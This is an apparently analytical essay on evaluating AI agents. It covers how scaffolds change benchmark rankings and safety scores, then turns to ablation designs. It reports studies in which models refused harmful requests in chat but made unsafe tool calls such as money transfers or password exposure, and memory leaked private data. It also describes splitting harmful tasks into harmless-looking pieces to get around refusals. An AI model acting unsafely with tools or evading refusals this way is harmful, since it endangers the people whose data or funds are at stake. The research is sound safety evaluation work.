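| Act (no written reasoning) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score drops by 0.267 from tool calling to ReAct, but all three models score lowest with ReAct, so most of that drop doesn't affect the ranking. Sonnet is first or tied for first in every scaffold. Only Haiku and GPT-4o switch places, with GPT-4o one task ahead in two scaffolds and one task behind in another.

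The team then ran Sonnet with tool calling again, changing nothing. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it passed two tasks it had failed before. The largest interaction in the table, for any two models and two scaffolds, is also 0.133. An interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard deviation is twice that of one score. The difference of 0.133 between the two runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.09 for one score and 0.19 for an interaction. This estimate is crude because it relies on one repeat, but it is enough to show that these 15 tasks are not enough to detect an interaction of the size in the table. The team presents the results as estimates and reports that none of its tests between the best and worst scaffolds was significant.

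An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues gives a clearer picture because it included repeat runs. They ran three models twice on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in a minimal scaffold, an improved one and a full one with self-checking and error recovery.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

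Comparing each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds gives nine cases, and the order reverses in six. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one problem in one of the two runs. The other three appear in both runs, so they aren't an accident of one run. For example, in both runs GLM trails GPT-5.4 by 2 or 3 points in the minimal scaffold and leads by 2 in the full one. Both runs used the same 100 problems, so they don't show whether a different 100 would give the same result.

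The team's headline figure is that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models. This ratio can't be used to judge a ranking, because it includes gains that all three models share, which cancel when the models are compared. In the table, the variance is 16.7 between the scaffolds' averages, 0.6 between the models' averages, and 1.8 from the interaction. Shared gains therefore make up about 90 percent of the variance credited to scaffolds. The interaction could still change the ranking, because its variance is three times that between the models' averages. Both ratios also reflect the design, since the team chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that differed greatly.

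These studies conflict mostly because they compare different sets of models. A change of scaffold can plausibly reorder models that are a few points apart, but it seldom moves a weak model past a strong one. This fits a study by Ndzomga, cited by Starace, in which the order of models stayed stable across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, although the scores themselves became hard to predict. In a wide range of models, most pairs are far apart, so that result is less reassuring for people using a leaderboard to choose between the top two or three.

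### Is the benchmark testing a model or a system?

People choosing an agent to deploy and people comparing models' capabilities often use the same score, though they need different information. A company choosing an agent needs to know how well a particular model works in a particular scaffold, and what that combination costs. It has no reason to average over scaffolds it will never use. Someone comparing two models' capabilities needs that average, or at least evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the scaffold.

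A single scaffold can also leave the model almost nothing to do. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test, seven models submitted identical data every time. When the team left retries, duplicate removal and submission to the models and compared the submissions with the correct records, four models scored 1.0, one scored 0.4 and two scored zero. The team concluded that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. Otherwise, the benchmark's developers should either return those decisions to the model or attribute the score to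 the whole system.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that no one should compare models by their agent scores unless the scaffolds are known. They propose a standard card for every result, listing the time and step limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logging, output checks and permissions. For comparing models, they accept either one fixed scaffold for all models or a grid that varies both model and scaffold, with at least two of each.

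Testing every model with a common scaffold removes the advantage of having a generally better scaffold, but the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold. If the scaffold's developers tuned it around one of the models, that model benefits. Another objection is that separating models from scaffolds is artificial because nobody deploys a model without one. That is a good reason to publish scores for model-scaffold pairs, but it doesn't justify listing those scores under the model's name alone.

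Disclosing the scaffold takes little effort and prevents the simplest mistake, because a reader who can see that two scores come from different scaffolds knows not to attribute the gap to the models. But disclosure doesn't show what the gap would have been in a shared scaffold. Benchmark developers can measure that by running a second scaffold and repeating some of the runs. The τ-bench team found that its reversal was within the noise after repeating only one of its twelve combinations.

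## Does a safety result for one part hold for the whole system?

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it a question directly and scoring the reply. They may then deploy the model in a scaffold that splits up the question, or adds tools or a second opinion. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolding changes the scores, and published the hypotheses and main analysis plan before collecting the data.

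The study tested the February 2026 versions of six models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model agrees with users who have stated their views. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound harmful.

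Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct let the model reason and use a few simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it. Map-reduce split each question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9 percent were safe with direct prompting, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that criterion. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95 percent interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

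The averages hide larger changes on single benchmarks, shown here in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent to direct prompting only because its gains on two benchmarks nearly cancel its loss on BBQ. With a different mix of questions, it could have failed the equivalence test. On BBQ, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent when the passage contained the answer and rose slightly when it didn't, so most people wouldn't call the loss bias.

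The critic's instructions were to look for bias, which may have pushed the models towards answering that the passage doesn't contain the answer. In a follow-up experiment that supports this, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how strongly the request for a bias review was worded. The strongest wording lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points, while the mildest changed it by less than 4 points. A strongly worded request to review for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six.

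Map-reduce's gain in the last row is also mixed. Three quarters of the requests in that row are harmless, so a model can score better by refusing less. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57.1 to 37.1 percent, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 94.4 to 83.2 percent.

### What the workers didn't see

Most of the questions are multiple choice, and map-reduce handles them in three steps. The first call reads the whole question and writes sub-questions. Separate worker calls then answer one sub-question each, without seeing the original question. A final call reads the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks an option.

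Gringras logged the text that reached each call in 150 runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first step and 75 of the inputs to the last, but in only 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs to the workers. The workers were therefore almost always answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options that had been missing from the workers' inputs.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the damage. Asking five models to reason step by step with the answer options visible changed their scores on 200 questions by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points. Gringras then gave every worker the options and an instruction to consider them, on 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA.

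| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The first three columns of numbers give safe answers out of 200. Across all the models, restoring the options recovers 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60 percent. Missing options are therefore a likely cause of much of the loss on these two benchmarks, though the new instruction may have contributed too. The remaining 40 percent could come from other missing context or from the splitting itself.

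### The effect of answer format

A question's format affects measured safety even when no scaffold splits the question. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

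A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps between the two formats reflect the change in scoring as well as any change in behaviour. The format can still affect which model does best. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 does best in multiple-choice form (57.1 percent, against 42.1 for Opus), but Opus does best in open-ended form (75.0 percent, against 60.0 for GPT-5.2).

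Scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA are higher for open-ended questions, yet map-reduce lowers both, so the open-ended format can't alone explain the drop. The drop more likely arises when the final call turns open answers into a choice. Half of the runs in the format experiment used three workers and a final call, but every worker saw the whole question. The multiple-choice total was 772 out of 1,100 both with this setup and with direct prompting, and the open-ended totals were almost the same (837 with this setup and 843 with direct prompting).

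Two scaffolds with the same name can therefore have different effects. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version built in LangChain, a popular agent framework, lowered it by 4. In the LangChain version, the workers also saw the original question.

### An average of almost zero

The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy differs greatly among the five models in this part of the study. It seems harmless in the overall result because the share of answers that resist the user's view rises by only 0.4 points.

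| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus and Llama answered the same questions in the same scaffold, and Opus's lead over Llama shrank from 38.0 points to 2.4, an interaction of 35.6 points. A developer who relied on the average would expect no change from either model.

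One possible reason is that Opus passed more information about the user to its workers. Half of its sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view on 18.7 percent of the questions with such mentions and 46.0 percent of those without. But the two groups contain different questions, and Gringras didn't vary the mentions experimentally. DeepSeek mentioned such details most often but lost only 4.2 points, so the mentions can't be the whole explanation.

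Across the study, the type of scaffold explains 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes, about a thirty-third of what the choice of benchmark explains. Effects that cancel across models and benchmarks add nothing to this figure. It is also small because each outcome is a single answer, scored 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. About 73.7 percent of all answers are safe, so the total variance is

0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194

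The four conditions' averages, from 0.686 to 0.759, have a variance of about 0.0009. Dividing that by 0.194 gives a little over 0.4 percent, close to the published figure, so a drop of 7.3 points looks negligible as a share of variance. Even Opus's loss of 16.8 points accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance in its own sycophancy scores across the two conditions. The change in points is more informative for a developer with one model and one use, and it can be very large. For example, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differs by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

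Gringras concludes that developers need to test the particular configuration they plan to deploy, and advises against relying on one overall safety score. The reliability of such a score is estimated at 0.251 using generalizability theory, the framework that Hardy and colleagues applied to agent benchmarks. But the interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the data barely constrain the reliability.

### How far to trust the numbers

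Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so its prompts and answer-reading rules might favor Opus. With Opus excluded from the results, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. An independent team would need to rebuild the software with another model to rule out subtler bias.

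The results also depend on the scoring rules. The main analysis counts unreadable answers as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss under map-reduce on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keywords, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the measured rate at which intermediate calls leaked information fell from 39.3 to 4.4 percent when a language model did the scoring.

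The scaffolds were also simpler than many commercial ones. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, but no web access, so its small average effect may not apply to agents that browse the web. None of the benchmarks measures deception or dangerous capabilities. The study gives good evidence that a scaffold can invalidate a safety score, but its 7.3-point figure shouldn't be used to correct other systems' scores.

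### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

In Gringras's study, the models only answered questions. An agent with tools can also do harm by acting. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (October 2026) compared answering with acting in five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each request in three versions: a chat message, a normal request to a model with tools, and a request with tools that pressured the model to comply. The tools could, for example, transfer money, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required approval.

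The table covers 384 harmful requests per model and the normal tool version.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refuse almost equally often in chat, but Qwen is more than twice as likely to carry out a request it had refused. Both models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat. Calculating from the table, Llama made unsafe calls on about 48 percent of the requests it had not refused, compared with 23 percent of those it had. For Qwen the figures are closer, at about 62 and 52 percent. Command R's rate is low partly because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those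 calls was unsafe.

Tools may not be the only cause of the gap. The chat versions don't mention tools, while the tool versions ask for particular ones, so tool access and wording change together, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Adding explicit safety rules to a neutral system prompt cut the rate in the last column from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

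The team also measured a signal in the models' residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring it to its chat level eliminated only 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models. It eliminated 90 percent in the fifth, Gemma, though that figure comes from a small number of calls. In most cases where the unsafe call disappeared, the model made no call at all, so the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

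### Memory that builds up

A module can also become less safe as its contents change. For example, an office assistant at a medical practice might store notes about one diabetic patient and later use them in a reply to another. This can happen without an attack, and a test with an empty memory would miss it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied how this risk changes as memory fills up.

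Counting violations over time would be misleading. When the researchers ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated with or without memory, while the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests on each copy, without letting the agent write to it. They then ran each request again with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

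With two sets of artificial office records, the rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for several memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed between about 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that keeps mainly recent material. Shuffling the order of past interactions reduced the rate considerably for one design but did not remove the upward trend. The amount of stored content therefore seems to matter more than its order.

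The team included requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. A randomly chosen set of requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The counting rule also leaves out any request that the agent handles unsafely without memory but safely with it, so the rates measure the harm memory does, not its net effect.

In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested coding agents that had saved a note describing a workflow that could expose passwords. They kept the note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer records. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and agent software, so the effect of the note depended on what else was in memory. Exposure also varied with the software, though the counts are small: GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in two of 20 tests in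 one program and six of 20 in the other.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Two mathematical papers from 2026 argue that testing parts separately, however thoroughly, cannot guarantee a safe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule produces a new capability only when all the capabilities it requires are present. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

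The smallest example has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one forbidden result, f. Suppose that one agent can read confidential files (u₁), another can send messages outside the company (u₂), and leaking a file (f) requires both. The only rule is

u₁ and u₂ together → f

The first agent alone can reach only u₁, and the second only u₂, so each passes its own safety test. Together they can reach f, which requires both u₁ and u₂, just as an AND gate in a network needs both of its inputs.

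The failure requires a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had one input, any chain leading to f would start from a single capability. Whichever agent held that capability could reach f alone and would have failed its own test. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and presents the contribution as applying it to AI agents. (Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.)

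Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. Much of their paper concerns a different limit on verifying safety, which applies even to one agent. An agent could run a harmless program and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. This agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, so none can decide for every such agent whether it is safe. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide this in principle, but it can still take an impractical amount of computation.

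These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that most combinations of safe parts are dangerous, or that any particular system is. Spera searched 900 records of tasks that use multiple tools for rules with several inputs, and found at least one in 42.6 percent of them. These rules are joint requirements, not accidents, and most are probably harmless, such as an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking.

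Some experiments measure failures, but under conditions designed to produce them. Franco and Gershenson cite one by Kothamasu and colleagues, in which models refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of harmful tasks presented whole. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and sent each piece in a separate session, refusals fell to between 5.5 and 16.6 percent. This shows that a determined user can get around refusals, but it doesn't measure how often safe agents cause harm together by accident.

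In Spera's model, developers who know all the rules can pool the agents' capabilities and quickly calculate everything the group can reach. Knowing all the rules is hard, though, and missing one could make an unsafe group look safe. The model also assumes that adding a capability never prevents anything, so it can't represent a monitor that blocks a dangerous call or a person who has to approve it. The calculation can identify which combinations need testing together, but developers would still have to test whether their safeguards stop those combinations.

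## When is changing one thing at a time good enough?

Testing k changes one at a time takes k + 1 runs, one for the starting system and one for each change, while testing every combination takes 2^k. For ten changes, that is 11 runs compared with 1,024. In the main ablation set-up in Hugging Face's playbook, training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about a day and a half on eight H100 chips, or 288 GPU-hours. Eleven such runs would take 3,168 GPU-hours. All 1,024 would take about 295,000, more than the 276,480 spent on the main run of SmolLM3, a larger model.

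Simple experiments are also easier to debug, because when a run with several changes fails, any of them could be the cause. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs model architectures by running one single-change experiment at a time. Its developers accepted the slower pace because parallel experiments would have made failures harder to diagnose. But bugs can also depend on combinations. Sengupta found a faulty normalisation program that let a model use information from the next token, but only at a particular layer width, and tests at smaller widths had missed it.

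One-at-a-time tests are also still useful if they stop early, because experimenters learn something from each finished run, whereas a half-finished balanced experiment can be hard to interpret. In a 2008 guest lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, the engineer Daniel Frey described a farm equipment maker that had planned about 30 experiments but could produce reports for only five. Broken test equipment and deadlines had ended many of the others.

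Often a developer only needs to know whether to add a part to their current system, and the simple test measures this by comparing the system with and without that part. The difference already includes any interactions with the existing parts, so there is no need to separate them. For example, Sengupta's attention gate had almost no effect on average across combinations, but it helped when added to the plain baseline, which is the result that matters to someone using that baseline.

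The saving disappears, however, if the alternative is a small balanced experiment. An orthogonal array, a kind of fractional factorial, can test seven changes in eight runs, the same number as one-at-a-time testing. In the array, each effect is the average of four runs minus the average of the other four. In the simple experiment, it is one run minus another. If the random error in a run has variance σ², the variances of the estimated effects are

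one at a time: σ² + σ² = 2σ²

array: σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

To match the array's precision, a developer would have to run each of the eight one-at-a-time settings four times, for a total of 32 runs.

### Three regularities

If every component interacted strongly with every other, we would learn little about 1,024 combinations from 11 runs. Engineers who plan experiments therefore rely on three regularities: few of the possible effects matter much, separate effects are usually larger than interactions, and the interactions that matter mostly involve parts with large separate effects. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) measured regularities among effects and interactions in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Frey, who supervised Li's thesis, said in the lecture that interactions in such experiments are typically about a quarter the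 size of the separate effects.

Engineers sprayed a ceramic coating onto metal using all 16 combinations of four settings, and measured how porous the coating was. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) reprints the 16 results, from which we can calculate four separate effects and eleven interactions. The separate effects account for 84 percent of the variation, including 53 percent from the fuel mixture alone. The interaction between the gas flow and the rate of detonations accounts for 10 percent, and the other ten interactions together account for 6 percent. These results fit the first two regularities, but they are weak evidence about the third because all four settings have sizeable effects.

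Interactions matter more in other systems. Frey and colleagues analysed 66 outcomes from 27 engineering experiments. In 35 of the outcomes, interactions accounted for less than a quarter of the variation due to the settings, but in 21 they accounted for more than half. These shares may be too high, because the team counted some random error as interaction. Four settings also have eleven possible interactions, which together can account for half the variation even if each is smaller than the typical effect of a single setting. Still, a new system may not be close to additive, even though most are.

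Changing one thing at a time is good enough for some AI systems. In Sengupta's training experiment, pairwise interactions account for only about 4 percent of the variation, if we ignore the higher-order interactions that the design can't separate. Five of the six detectable pairwise interactions involve mixture of experts or Muon, the two changes with the largest separate effects. Removing random sets of attention heads from GPT-2 small also does roughly as much damage as we would predict from removing each head alone. But researchers usually study heads that seem to be involved in the same behaviour, and those are more likely to compensate for one another.

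The regularities can hold even where one-at-a-time tests fail. In GPT-2 small, the name-movers add 0.64 to the margin, averaged over the cases with and without the backups. The backups' average effect is 0.66. The interaction, halved to put it on the same scale as in Sengupta's contrasts, is 0.36 in size, so both separate effects are larger than the interaction, as the second regularity predicts. But those averages come from a balanced comparison. A leave-one-out test of the name-movers always leaves the backups in place, so it gives an effect of only 0.28, less than half the name-movers' average.

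### Keeping each change that helps

Hugging Face recommends testing a promising change against the current baseline and, if it works, adding it to the baseline for the next test. Frey calls this adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation. Each change is tested alongside the ones already accepted, unlike when every change is tested against the original system and the successful ones are combined afterward.

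To illustrate with the coating data, suppose an engineer wants to lower porosity and starts with a lean fuel mixture, low gas flow, two detonations per second and a short spraying distance.

| Change tested | Porosity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.31% | |
| Richer fuel | 2.13% | Keep |
| Higher gas flow | 2.17% | Reject |
| Four detonations per second | 1.02% | Keep |
| Longer distance | 3.43% | Reject |

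Changing one setting at a time finds the best of the 16 combinations in five runs, but this depends partly on luck. If the engineer had started with rich fuel and high gas flow and tested the detonation rate first, porosity would have risen from 2.17 to 4.57 percent, and the engineer would have rejected the faster rate. Testing the other three settings would then have led to low gas flow and a porosity of 2.13 percent. One more run, testing the detonation rate again, would have reached 1.02 percent. Early decisions are therefore worth retesting after later ones have changed the system.

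Adapting also prevents the worst mistake in the search-and-encyclopedia example. A developer who removes search loses nothing, but then finds that removing the encyclopedia as well lowers the score by 30 points, and so keeps the encyclopedia. Synergy is harder to handle. A developer who starts with neither sugar nor stirring will reject both, because neither helps alone, while one who starts with both and tries removing each will keep them.

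Frey and colleagues compared the adaptive method with orthogonal arrays in simulations based on the 66 outcomes, using the same number of runs for both methods and adding different amounts of random error. The table shows the average improvement on a scale where 0 is the average of all combinations and 100 is the best combination. Each cell lists the adaptive method's result first, then the array's. At a noise level of 1, random error varies the results as much as the settings do.

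| Share of variation from interactions | No noise | Noise 0.4 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 100, 99 | 94, 94 | 69, 75 |
| 10 to 25% | 96, 90 | 86, 86 | 64, 70 |
| 25 to 50% | 86, 67 | 77, 63 | 56, 50 |
| More than 50% | 80, 39 | 72, 37 | 59, 35 |

The adaptive method tends to do better than the array if the noise is less than a quarter the size of the effects, or if interactions account for more than a quarter of the variation. It does worse when interactions are weak and the noise is strong, because the array averages out more of the noise.

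One-at-a-time testing has its largest advantage over a small array where interactions are strongest, because interactions hurt both methods but hurt the array more. When an array tests seven changes in eight runs, each separate effect is aliased with interactions between other changes, so a strong interaction can make a harmful change look helpful. The engineer then picks the best setting for each change from these estimates and may choose a combination that nobody has run, whereas the adaptive one-at-a-time method ends with a system that has already been tested.

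Frey also described a mathematical model of the method in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. With seven changes and little noise, testing eight of the 128 possible combinations achieves about 80 percent of the possible improvement. Each early test adds about a seventh of the possible improvement. The experiment can't identify the interactions, but any one of them has up to about a 60 percent chance of ending up helping the system, and the largest can have about an 80 percent chance. When the noise is as large as the changes' separate effects, the adaptive method and the array perform equally well if interactions are about a quarter of the size of those effects, which Frey considers typical.

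Frey found that a good starting point mattered much more than the order of the tests, so changing one thing at a time works better for developers who begin with a proven recipe. For people with a larger budget, he found that running four adaptive series from different starting points and taking the best result beat a single fractional factorial that used the same 32 runs.

These results come from manufacturing and other engineering systems, and the 66 outcomes involved at most six settings. Frey and colleagues warn against applying their figures to systems with more settings. They also compared the method only with the smallest balanced designs, which have the most aliasing.

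### A better system or a better explanation?

Frey acknowledges that the adaptive method improves a system but gives engineers less knowledge of why it improved. He thinks this is a good trade for a car maker with three months to meet an emissions standard, but a bad one if other engineers will use the results to design later cars. It is usually also a bad trade for researchers who want to explain a model or publish a method for others to use.

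AI agents now run adaptive searches at a much larger scale. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which together sped up a larger model's training by 11 percent. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the system runs each experiment for five minutes and then keeps or discards the change.

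The test on the larger model is good evidence that the 20 changes work as a set. It doesn't show how much each contributes, and some may contribute nothing. That hardly matters to a developer who wants faster training, but a researcher couldn't use the log of accepted changes to rank the ideas. A change the agent tested early may have helped more than it would have later, and one it rejected early might have helped the final system.

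ACDC, an automated circuit search, tests one connection at a time and permanently deletes those that seem not to matter. When two inputs are redundant, it keeps only one. This is good enough for finding a small circuit that performs the task, but not for listing everything in the model that can perform it.

### When to distrust a one-at-a-time result

The first thing to check is whether the effect is large compared with the noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly modify a prompt, program or scaffold and keep the version that scores better. When both versions answer the same n questions, the typical random error in the difference between their scores is

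√(v/n)

where v is the variance of the difference on a single question. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. In the paper's experiments v was about 0.03 to 0.2, so the error on 100 questions is 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 300 to 2,000 questions. Many choices between agent modules depend on differences of a few points, and Liu's repeated runs reordered several of the closest.

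If a developer keeps every change that scores higher, a change with no effect has up to a 50% chance of being kept. A winner chosen from several candidates also needs a second test, as in Liu's experiments. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel recommended one-at-a-time experiments only for effects at least three or four times as large as the random error. Frey's results suggest this rule is too strict for someone who only wants a better system, but it is still sensible for someone who wants to measure how much a component contributes.

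A developer who has tested seven changes separately in eight runs can test all seven together in one more. If the joint gain differs from the sum of the separate gains, the changes may interact. Comparing the joint gain with each separate gain is not enough. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that no single component of a mature training recipe matched the full recipe's performance, and concludes that researchers must also study interactions. They should, but that result alone is not evidence of interactions, because it would also occur if the components' gains simply added up.

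This check can miss compensation by parts outside the test. The three name-movers pass it almost perfectly because the test leaves the backups in place. A small effect is therefore suspect when other parts could do the same job, particularly in a network whose parts were trained together. It is also suspect when a component's direct contribution is much larger than the loss from removing it, or when adding the component to a bare system gives a different result from removing it from the full one. A score close to its maximum can also make a useful component look useless, as in some of the charter experiments.

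A result can also become outdated. A test of a module with one model is weak evidence about how it will work with the next model, and a test of a training change at one scale is weak evidence about its effect at the next scale. *PEAR* (2026) describes a related problem in commercial search engines, where changing traffic makes scores from different times hard to compare. A change may look better because it was tested on a day with easier traffic, and the developer then uses it as the baseline for later tests. Rerunning the old baseline alongside each new candidate would prevent this.

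A long run of rejected changes doesn't show that a system is close to its best. The architecture-research agent's developers note that keeping or discarding each change forces a greedy search, in which every step has to improve the result. Such a search can miss changes that help only when made together.

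## Which experimental designs hold up?

The right experimental design depends on the question: which system to build, how much each part contributes, which parts back each other up, or whether a result will hold in other settings. A design that suits one of these questions can mislead on another, even in a system with only three components.

Suppose the agent in the search-and-encyclopedia example can also have a fact-checker (C), which compares a draft answer with whatever the agent has looked up. The fact-checker adds 10 points if the agent has at least one source, and nothing otherwise.

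| Sources | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| Search (A) | 50 | 60 |
| Encyclopedia (B) | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 50 | 60 |

One way to turn these scores into a value for each component is to calculate its main effect, which is the average score of the combinations that include the component minus the average score of those that don't.

| Method | Runs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
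| Add-one-in | 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Main effects, all combinations | 8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Main effects, only A, B, C and ABC | 4 | 20 | 20 | −10 |

Add-one-in makes the fact-checker look useless, and leave-one-out makes both sources look useless. The main effects from all eight combinations are close to the Shapley values because both average each component's effect over the same cases. Search adds 30 points by itself, 0 alongside the encyclopedia, 40 alongside the fact-checker and 0 alongside both. The main effect weights these four cases equally, while the Shapley value gives the first and last a third of the weight each and the other two a sixth each. The last row of the table is the worst because a developer who believed it would remove a component that never does harm.

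### Which system to build

A developer who only wants a good system can use the adaptive one-at-a-time method. Suppose they start from the full agent. Removing search doesn't lower the score, so they leave it out. Removing the encyclopedia would then lower the score by 40 points, and removing the fact-checker would lower it by 10, so they keep both. After four runs, they have a two-component agent that scores 60. Starting from the bare agent is riskier here. A developer who tries the fact-checker first will reject it, and will stop at 50 points unless they try it again after adding a source.

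Removing several components at once can take even fewer runs. If a system scores as well without five of its components, one run is enough to justify deleting all five. The developer doesn't have to assume anything about how the components interact, because the run compares the two systems they are choosing between. If the score falls, the developer can split the group and try each half.

Experiments designed to measure each part's contribution don't always show which system is best. In Sengupta's training experiment, the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the sixteen combinations tested, at both seeds. The attention gate had almost no effect on average, so a developer might want to drop it, but Sengupta didn't test the model with only the other four changes. Sengupta points out that the gate's small average effect doesn't show whether dropping it would help.

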